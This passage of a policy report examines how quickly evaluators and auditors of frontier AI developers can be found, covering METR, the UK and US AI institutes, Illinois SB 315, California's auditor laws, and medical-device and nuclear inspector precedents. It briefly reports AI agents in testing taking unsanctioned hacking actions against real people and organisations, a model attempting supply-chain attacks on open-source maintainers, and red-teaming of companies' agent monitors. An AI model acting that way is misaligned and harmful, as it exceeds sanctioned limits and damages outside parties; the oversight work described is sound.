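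METR can help others enter the field even if it can't hire quickly itself. It has said that it wants to develop methods anyone can use and doesn't want to discourage competitors. It has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. New groups can use Hawk instead of building their own system, but a flaw in widely shared software could affect many evaluators at once, so evaluators would still need some tests of their own.

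Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubts that six people can audit Anthropic, suggests judging the company by whether it increases the number of embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. He told Global Security Mag that the current arrangement is a pilot and that people should treat its findings that way. More evaluators would certainly see more, but for now Anthropic could most easily get them from METR, which would leave fewer for OpenAI and for the companies that METR has barely examined. Pairing METR's staff with less experienced researchers from other organisations would add people without taking them from another company. This would slow the first few projects, and developers would have to vet unfamiliar people before giving them access, but those researchers could later lead projects of their own.

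## Government institutes with standing access agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ their own evaluators, so the two governments don't have to wait until METR has someone free. The institutes' agreements with developers also cover models that haven't been trained yet. These institutes are the closest thing that exists to auditors on standby, but their agreements are voluntary and set no public deadline for starting work, so they are not strictly standby arrangements.

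### How long the institutes took to build

The British institute dates from November 2023, according to the OECD's entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). By 5 February 2024 it had taken on 23 new researchers and begun testing models before release, according to its own list of updates (AI Security Institute, 2026). It published its first results on 20 May, about six months after it opened. That is quick for a government body, but the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023, and its February progress report was already the third.

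The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took longer. It followed from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, ten months after the order. The institute published its first test of a company's model 82 days later. It ran that test jointly with the British institute, which had by then been testing unreleased models for at least nine months.

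| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | November 2023 | Executive order of October 2023 |
| First new researchers | 23 by 5 February 2024 | – |
| First announced agreements with developers | – | 29 August 2024 |
| First published test | 20 May 2024 | 19 November 2024, with the UK |
| Current staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's total |
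| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute, which reports about four times as many technical staff as METR lists. The American staffing figure comes from a comparison in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which suggests that CAISI has dozens of people, not hundreds. Transformer also puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, but the ratio of eight in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) fits the published budgets better.

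CAISI's budget has not changed for three years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill that would double it, though the bill's sponsor thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that people able to test models can easily earn more in the private sector. The British government is spending more. In October 2026 it promised its institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost two years of the institute's current budget.

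### What the developers have agreed to

The American agreements of August 2024 are memoranda of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to get access to each company's major new models before and after release. They also provide for joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that none of this is legally binding. The memoranda are more specific than a pledge because they name the evaluator and the kind of access, but a company could stop cooperating without breaking a contract.

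CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these also cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so CAISI can see what the models can do as well as how effective their filters are. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements.

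The terms NIST announced include no minimum testing period, no right to interview employees or see training data, no duty for anyone to publish, and no requirement that a company delay a release because of what CAISI found. Standing agreements can also change. CAISI renegotiated its older ones to match the new administration's instructions, so the original terms lasted less than 21 months.

The British institute also gets its models under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News notes. It announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, on the same day as CAISI's. It had been testing unreleased models for about two years by then, so it evidently didn't need those documents to start.

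### How quickly the UK institute publishes

The best-documented case occurred in the institute's own tests. In July 2026, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access and without the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this activity.

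According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all the transcripts using automated scans and expert reading. They also contacted the people affected and worked with GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place. The institute published its account on 4 August, seven days after noticing the traffic and the same day Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

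The two other cases are ordinary evaluations. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Six days later, the AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reported a marked improvement in the model's ability to carry out long cyberattacks. According to Digital Today, the institute published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 17 days after the first.

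The institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It published its own post on this 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* described some of the findings in early September, so readers waited less than 25 days for those.

| Subject in 2026 | Starting point | Institute's publication | Days |
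|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April | 13 April | 6 |
| July incident: what happened | Detected 28 July | 4 August | 7 |
| July incident: why Mythos 5 did it | Detected 28 July | 23 October | 87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release began 3 September | 28 September | 25 |

None of these figures is a deployment lag, which can't be calculated without the date the institute received the model. The institute did not give that date when it published on Mythos Preview, and it may have had the model for weeks before 7 April or for only a few days. The institute and the developers could easily publish these dates. Readers could then see whether government testers get more time than private ones.

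### Whether the agreements explain the speed

The July tests provide some evidence that standing agreements save time. On 28 July the institute was already running Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without their cyber filters, as part of a routine exercise. The outside investigators at OpenAI did not yet have agreed terms or an unfiltered model, both of which an evaluator with a standing agreement usually has already.

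However, agreements with developers probably did little to speed up the seven-day report on the incident, because the institute was investigating itself. Unlike the outside investigators at OpenAI, it had the transcripts on its own systems and did not need a company's permission to read them. Anthropic was in the same position that month and disclosed its first three incidents about as quickly.

Staff numbers matter too. An organisation with more than 100 technical staff can have one team testing for cyber abilities while others work on biology or persuasion, and it can move people when something goes wrong. METR is much less able to do this.

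The type of work probably explains more than either. To test a model, an evaluator mainly needs access to it and a set of tasks, which can be prepared before the model exists. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for the company's engineers to collect transcripts or for its lawyers to decide which employees may talk. The results also contain fewer trade secrets, so there should be less to redact. An audit of company practices requires all of these steps, and most of them can hold up the whole audit.

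METR's record supports this. It published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic released the model, though it is not a government institute and does not have 100 technical staff. Its studies of Anthropic's practices took far longer, so familiarity between the two organizations can't explain the difference in speed.

The institute also takes longer to answer harder questions. It could say within a week what Mythos 5 had done, but it took 87 days to publish its investigation of why, even though it had the transcripts from the start. No standing agreement would have removed the need for that analysis.

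Standing agreements seem to save roughly the time that the two sides would otherwise spend negotiating each test. For OpenAI and METR in July that was nine days, which is a large share of a test that lasts a week or two but a much smaller share of a three-month investigation. The estimate is rough because nobody has published comparable dates for the same institute with and without an agreement.

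The institute's work on the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents would be a better comparison with METR, because it resembles METR's embedded exercise at Anthropic much more than it resembles a test of a finished model. The institute has a team that attacks these monitors, and it published some early lessons on 23 July. If the institute also published the dates it requested and received access to the monitors, outsiders could see whether its standing relationships also help with work inside a company.

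### No power to insist

Neither institute can compel a developer to provide a model, whereas the European Commission can legally demand access. According to Transformer, nobody in the US government or at the AI companies has to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government blocked it in 2026, but testing quickly did not help much. The results seem to have had little influence on the decision because the people who made it were listening to others.

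In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

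The Associated Press reported that CAISI still wasn't publishing by 8 November. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent director. Two former officials said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry.

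CAISI kept testing models, so it may have been starting work as quickly as before, but the public no longer saw its results unless the British institute published them. In July the British institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. U.S. officials finished a broader voluntary framework for testing in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

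The British institute has had more stable support, but politics has affected it too. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Burnham's new government disbanded the institute's department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. Being closer to the prime minister may offset some of the disruption.

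The institute also depends on models from another country. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that on 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the newest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". He did not explain what that work involved, but the wording suggests that access was not automatic. The US government had already used export controls against Anthropic's models that year, so it could probably block the institute's access even if the developer wanted to cooperate.

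Despite its money and staff, the British institute still relies on the small group of evaluators. After its July incident, it could investigate its own tests within a week, but it had to negotiate an outside review with METR, as any other organization would. On 4 August the two were still working out the scope.

British politicians have started to ask whether voluntary access is enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, put the question to Narayan in September, in a letter about the attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Such investigations are closer to METR's work at OpenAI than to testing models before release. Unless the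 unit gets a legal right of access to transcripts and staff, it will have to ask the developer, and the same negotiations could delay it by days or weeks.

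## Laws that set a date for audits

Illinois has made outside audits compulsory for the largest AI developers, which neither the UK government nor the US federal government has done. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Developers and auditors have 544 days from the signing, just under 18 months, to prepare.

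The legislature needed much less time. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, dates the first Senate amendment to 11 May and final passage to 29 May. The House voted for the bill 110 to 0, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it.

Other governments have dealt with audits in different ways, and most of them stop short of requiring one.

| Instrument | Who must have an audit or evaluation | Who may do it | From when | If the developer finds no auditor |
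|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above two size thresholds | An independent third party with "demonstrated competence" | 1 January 2028 | No exception; penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Organisations can apply for a state designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No duty to have one |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors only | 1 January 2029 | No duty to have one |
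| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | No duty to have one |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it, for their riskiest models | Qualified independent external evaluators | August 2025 | The developer may go ahead but must allow for the added uncertainty |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | An external auditor | No enforceable date | No legal penalty |

### What Illinois requires

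The duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

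The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework and meets the other duties in the same section of the Act, such as publishing a report with each new model. The Act limits the audit to that section, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the company's obligations under the whole Act. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.

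The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise on each. Auditors can therefore fault a company more easily for breaking a strong promise than for making a weak one.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and must have employed or contracted with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result of the audit.

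Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that Illinois has no licence, register or professional board for these auditors. They expect accounting firms to struggle to combine technical expertise with their usual audit methods, while AI evaluators have that expertise but usually test models instead of checking compliance. Malackowski and Malackowski co-founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from a new auditing profession, but they describe the gap accurately.

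They go too far, however, in suggesting that the law forbids auditors who have research relationships with the developers. It forbids only a financial interest, which it does not define. METR refuses payment from AI companies, so its past research with them would probably not disqualify it. The free computing credits it accepts are harder to judge. Faculty might have more trouble auditing Anthropic, because Faculty's parent company, Accenture, does business with Anthropic.

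Auditors will have a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the Act. The developer can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The Act gives them no explicit right to interview employees or run models. This could matter a lot, since METR uncovered an error in 2025 by asking Anthropic questions, and the documents had not revealed it.

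The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, a shorter wait than the 72 days for the summary of the embedded exercise at OpenAI. The developer chooses what to redact, within limits such as trade secrets and national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so Illinois would struggle to tell whether a company had removed too much.

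The 30 days start only when the company receives the report, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer could apparently hire an auditor late in 2028, receive the report in 2029 and still comply. Very early audits would also be of limited use, because the Illinois duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day. An auditor could read the frameworks that large developers already have to publish under California's law, but would have little conduct under the Illinois rules to check. The first useful reports are therefore likely to come well after 1 January 2028.

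### If a developer can't find an auditor

Illinois makes no exception for a developer that looks for an auditor but can't find one. The Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit, at their second level of assurance, costs $1 million or more, so the largest first penalty is about the price of one. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which probably worries a large developer more than the money. But a developer that had contacted every credible auditor could reasonably ask for a small penalty.

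The lack of an exception may also encourage developers to hire whoever is available. If METR and the other experienced evaluators are busy, a consulting firm with one safety specialist on contract might satisfy the competence rule. Such a firm could check whether the developer held the meetings and signed the forms its framework requires, but it might not notice if the developer's tests were too easy for the model.

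The European Union takes nearly the opposite approach. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. If a model poses systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole, signatories must test it themselves and also have qualified independent external evaluators test it. This external testing is a model evaluation rather than a company audit, as those terms were used earlier.

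The code contains two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an adequate assessment. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early but could not appoint anyone suitable, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a search, not as a fixed minimum.

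The second exception is sensible when the field is so small, since a strict rule could delay a fairly safe model for months because of a shortage its developer did not cause. But a call for evaluators that lasts 20 business days, or about four weeks, could easily fail even if suitable people existed. Anthropic took up to 33 days to get METR's people in place and OpenAI took 65 days to sign its agreements, and both already knew the evaluators. The company would also have little reason to attract evaluators with better access or a longer testing period, because a failed search lets it release the model on schedule.

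The risk is therefore unqualified auditors in Illinois and no auditors in the EU. A better rule might excuse a failed search only if the developer had started looking months in advance, published the terms it offered and explained why each evaluator declined. Regulators could then tell whether the search failed because evaluators were scarce or because the offer was unattractive.

### California's designation and register

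California has passed two laws about auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a first-in-the-nation framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on his office's website, the state must certify these organisations by 1 January 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires less. By that date, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and criteria, and develop procedures for suspending organisations that do poor work. The law sets no date for the first designation.

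A California designation would help a developer choose a competent auditor, but California may not publish its criteria until the day the Illinois audit duty begins. A developer that wants to start its first audit early in 2028 would then have to choose without them. The agency has 479 days to publish the criteria and must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It could help developers by publishing draft criteria in 2027.

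Under SB 813, an audit against a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A careful company might voluntarily buy an audit to strengthen its defence, but one that expects a bad result has a reason to avoid an audit, because the report could help the plaintiff.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering. If the agency waits until the deadline to open the register, every auditor will need a registration number that same day. Opening it a few months early would avoid this.

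Registered auditors must also follow independence rules. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The digest of the final version mentions neither ban. Dropping them would weaken the protection against conflicts of interest but keep more auditors available, because the field recruits heavily from the developers.

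The public can report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state can remove those who break the rules. These measures would provide some of the discipline that Malackowski and Malackowski find missing in Illinois, but not until a year after the Illinois audits begin.

### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions and structure of the amended New York law and California's earlier transparency law. Illinois added the audit requirement. New York and California only require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under those two laws,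 a company can choose how much outside assessment to promise.

DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits. A discussion draft creates no legal duty, so evaluators can't safely hire staff because of it. Virginia has only asked state officials to study whether a similar system would work.

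The Act lets developers comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of undergoing the Illinois audit, if the federal document requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. This would spare companies a second, similar audit and free some auditors for other work.

The White House accord on superintelligence is unlikely to count as a law that sets a date for audits, because it is voluntary. A company that appoints no auditor, or gives one very little access, does not break any law. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

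The accord also seems to leave companies much freedom to decide what an external auditor does. OpenAI linked its four agreements of November 2026 to the accord, although none of them covers OpenAI's own safety commitments. If agreements like these satisfy the accord, a company can comply without an audit in the strict sense.

### How many auditors 2028 will need

The number of companies the Illinois law covers is uncertain, partly because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they use. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, and Illinois will publish a list of those that file. Evaluators should therefore have a much better count about a year before the audits begin.

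Until then, any estimate depends on assumptions. The low case below includes five companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The middle case adds Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The high case uses a total of 12, to allow for Chinese developers that operate in Illinois and for companies that grow past the thresholds.

The team sizes and durations come from work already described. The Hugging Face investigation had three people, while METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI had six each. METR's longer document reviews took about two months, and Apollo's project took four. The high case assumes a permanent team at every company.

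| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Auditors per company | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Length of each audit | 2 months | 4 months | All year |
| Total work, in person-years | 2.5 | 16 | 72 |
| Auditors needed if companies spread the audits over the year | 4 | 24 | 108 |
| Auditors needed if all the audits happen at once | 15 | 48 | 108 |

The figures for spread-out audits assume that each auditor spends eight months of the year on audits and the rest on training, leave and other work. In the middle case, the 192 person-months of work require 24 people, about as many as METR's whole technical staff in November 2026. If all eight companies want their audits at the same time, they need 48. Timing makes no difference in the high case because the teams are permanent. Keeping their 72 posts filled all year takes 108 people.

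The middle case is probably the most realistic for a serious audit, but not everyone on the team needs METR's skills. Much of the work is checking records, responsibilities and internal controls, which accountants and security auditors already know how to do. If two of the six must understand frontier models in depth, eight audits would need 16 such specialists if run simultaneously, or eight if spread over the year. The field could plausibly find that many by 2028, though most would have to come from organisations that are already busy.

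The estimate leaves out pre-release tests, embedded teams, incident investigations and evaluations under the EU code, all of which need the same specialists. AI agents could do some of the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, but someone would still have to judge what the agents found. Money is a smaller problem, because eight audits at $1 million each would cost $8 million a year, which companies of this size can easily afford.

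### What a deadline 18 months away can do

The Illinois law requires that an audit take place, that the auditor see the necessary materials, and that a version of the report be published within 30 days of delivery. This makes it partly a pre-commitment, because developers can't withdraw these terms when they expect criticism, as they could withdraw a pledge. But it isn't a standby arrangement, because it doesn't name an auditor or require anyone to be ready to start.

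A known date gives evaluators a reason to hire, since several rich customers will need an audit every year, but it does not provide the money to hire in 2027. Illinois uses the fees it collects from developers to administer the Act, not to train auditors. A new evaluator would have to pay its staff for months before its first contract, or find a donor or investor willing to wait.

The demand might also not appear. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed the law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers. Congress might override the law, or the legislature might postpone it. California's lawmakers moved the dates in AB 1405 from 2027 to 2029 before the bill had passed. An evaluator that hires 20 people for January 2028 bears most of the cost if the date is postponed, but one that waits until the date is certain will be short of staff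 if it isn't.

Developers can reduce this risk by signing contracts early. Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to significantly limit the number of qualified auditors at first, and advises companies to start looking now. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one. Trials in 2027 would give new auditors practice, settle the security rules and bring some of the work forward. A developer that pays for a trial helps train auditors its rivals may also hire, but it gets first claim on people who know its systems.

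If developers wait instead, many of them could approach the same few auditors late in 2027. Europe had a similar problem with medical devices. Because the law sets no deadline for finished reports, companies could reduce the crowding by starting their audits at different times during 2028, but the law doesn't require them to coordinate. Illinois could ask each company to choose a different quarter, which would halve the number of auditors needed in the middle case.

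Companies that qualify later get much less time, with only 90 days from the day they first count as large developers. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a company that already has a frontier model and whose revenue passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor by 1 April. Talks as long as OpenAI's in the autumn of 2026 would take 65 of those 90 days. A growing company would be wise to start looking for an auditor before it crosses the threshold.

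The annual audit would also do little to shorten delays like those that followed the incidents of July 2026. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but not to let outsiders investigate them. An auditor who already had security clearance and knew the company's records could start sooner than a new one, but only if the contract covered incidents as well as the annual audit.

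## Medical device certifiers and resident inspectors recruited after the rules changed

Like Illinois, the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required inspections before there were enough people to carry them out. The EU did so for medical devices in 2017, and the NRC did so for nuclear power plants in 1977. Both needed years to get enough inspectors, even though they could draw on people who already knew much of the work.

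### Europe's notified bodies

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies check riskier medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. Member states approve these organisations, according to a factsheet by the European Commission (2023). The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017, introduced stricter rules for devices and required every notified body to apply for approval again. A pacemaker manufacturer, for example, couldn't get a certificate under the new rules until its notified body had been assessed and reapproved.

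The new rules were due to apply from 26 May 2020, but on 23 April 2020 the EU postponed them for a year because of the pandemic. Manufacturers then had until 26 May 2024 to replace certificates issued under the old rules.

| Year | Approved bodies at year's end | Date of the other counts | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
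| 2021 | 25 | September 2021 | 3,920 | 502 |
| 2022 | 36 | October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 42 | October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| 2024 | 50 | October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| 2025 | 52 | October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 |

The numbers of approved bodies come from *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), both by Team-NB, the certifiers' trade association. These numbers agree with official figures for late 2022 and early 2026. The other columns come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission paid for.

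Subtracting certificates from applications doesn't give the backlog, because manufacturers withdrew some applications and certifiers refused others. By February 2026, almost 10,000 of the applications were only for changes to an existing certificate. One application can also lead to several certificates.

The old certificates are a better guide. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), 21,376 of them were due to expire between January 2023 and 26 May 2024, most in the last five months of that period. By October 2022, notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 new certificates.

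### Why the certificates took so long

As of December 2021, the whole process of approving a certifier took 842 days on average, though the European Commission says cases varied considerably. AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details* describes how national regulators and the Commission set up a joint team to assess each applicant, which then has to correct the problems the team finds. At the average pace, an organisation had to apply by early February 2018, ten months after the EU adopted the regulation, to be ready for the original start date. In January 2023, 26 applicants were still waiting and only three were at an advanced stage.

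A newly approved body still needed time to issue its first certificates. In early 2026, most notified bodies took 13 to 18 months after signing a contract to certify a manufacturer's quality management system. About half took that long to certify a system and a product together, and most of the rest took longer. If a certifier waited 842 days for approval and then took 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer, it would issue its first certificate about three and a half years after applying. The Austrian National Public Health Institute also found that 13 of the 52 approved bodies had never certified a system and a product together. Some may have had few requests, but the number of approved bodies probably overstates how much work they could do.

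In November 2022, notified bodies estimated that at their current rate they would have issued around 7,000 certificates by May 2024, about a third of the number due to expire. The estimate was slightly low, since they had issued 6,978 by the end of February 2024 and 8,900 by the end of June. Even the actual pace would have left many manufacturers unable to sell devices that hospitals used.

On 6 January 2023 the Commission proposed to move the deadline, and EU lawmakers agreed later that year. Manufacturers of the riskiest devices, including many implants, now have until the end of 2027, and the others have until the end of 2028. The extension helped only manufacturers that had already taken steps towards a new certificate. Under the proposal, for example, a company whose old certificate had expired qualified only if it had signed a contract with a notified body before the expiry date or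 received special treatment from a national authority. Limiting the extension in this way was better than postponing the deadline for everyone, which would have rewarded companies for waiting.

Regulators also made the work easier by allowing partly remote audits, removing obstacles to hiring qualified staff, and deferring the notified bodies' own first full reassessment, which freed time for the bodies and the officials who check them. Between September 2021 and October 2022, notified bodies issued about 114 certificates a month. In the two years to February 2026 they issued about 460 a month, four times as many, although the number of bodies had grown by less than half since 2022. Most of the gain therefore came from each body issuing more certificates, but the figures don't show how much of that was due to the easier rules and how much to larger staffs, practice, or applications from earlier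 years reaching the final stage.

By 2026 the shortage of certifiers had largely ended. Only 30 of the 524 reasons that notified bodies gave for refusing applications concerned their own lack of resources. This measure is imperfect because a busy certifier can make applicants wait instead of refusing them. But RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes a consultant who says some notified bodies have started to run short of work.

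New certificates still took more than a year, and manufacturers were responsible for much of that time. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 bodies said that half or fewer of the submissions they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025), a summary of an earlier survey, puts the manufacturers' share of the process time at 58 per cent. Team-NB (2023) had already complained about late and incomplete applications. Certifiers have an interest in blaming their clients, but the Commission also thought that many manufacturers were unprepared. OpenAI's slow delivery of transcripts in August 2026 was a similar problem that more investigators wouldn't have solved.

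Approving inspectors can take years, so a government should start well before it requires anyone to hire them. If an AI verification organisation applied to California on 1 January 2028 and the state took 842 days to designate it, the designation would come in April 2030, more than two years after the Illinois audits begin. California should be quicker, because it doesn't have to involve other governments.

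The EU could postpone its medical device deadline with fairly little risk, because the devices already had certificates under the old rules and many had been in use for years. AI developers have no earlier audits that a legislature could extend. If Illinois postponed its audits until there were enough auditors, the developers would release several generations of models without any required audit.

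### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

In the 1970s, NRC inspectors travelled to nuclear plants from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site. The NRC therefore relied heavily on the owners' statements and records, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. After a two-year trial of inspectors who lived near the plants, the NRC's commissioners approved full-time resident inspectors in June 1977.

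In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In July, the commissioners decided to place at least two resident inspectors at most sites, which roughly doubled the number planned by September 1980, from 76 to 157.

| Date | Residents on site | Target for that date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1978 | 8 | 22 |
| End of December 1978 | 18 | – |
| 30 September 1979 | 40 | 49 |
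| 30 November 1979 | 57 | – |
| 30 September 1980 | – | 157 |
| December 1980 | 94% of the target | – |

The last row comes from the NRC's *Task I.B.2*, and the others come from *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980). If the target was still 157 in December 1980, the NRC had about 148 resident inspectors, or 94 per cent of the target. It regarded that percentage as roughly the most it could maintain, because inspectors kept leaving and replacing them took time.

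The NRC took 42 months from the original approval to reach this level, and 17 months from the decision to expand. According to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, every operating site had resident inspectors by 1981, about four years after the approval.

Late funding caused much of the early delay. The NRC got no money for the programme until July 1978, 13 months after the commissioners approved it. That left less than three months to meet its first target, which it missed mainly because it was difficult to move people at short notice. Inspectors who moved lost an average of $5,000 on selling one home and buying another, and one reported losing $14,000. In 1979 the Three Mile Island accident also slowed the programme, because the NRC diverted staff to deal with it. METR faced the same competing demands on its staff after the attack on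 Hugging Face.

Once residents were in place, an inspector could get to the plant after an incident with almost no delay. In one case, a reactor shut down late at night and an operator phoned the resident at home. The resident returned to the plant, assessed the situation, and told NRC headquarters that there was no serious problem. Residents also spent 53 per cent of their working time on inspections, about twice the share for regional inspectors. That share could have been higher if the NRC had organised the residents' offices better, since some spent over 15 per cent of their time collecting their mail.

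### Where the NRC found its inspectors

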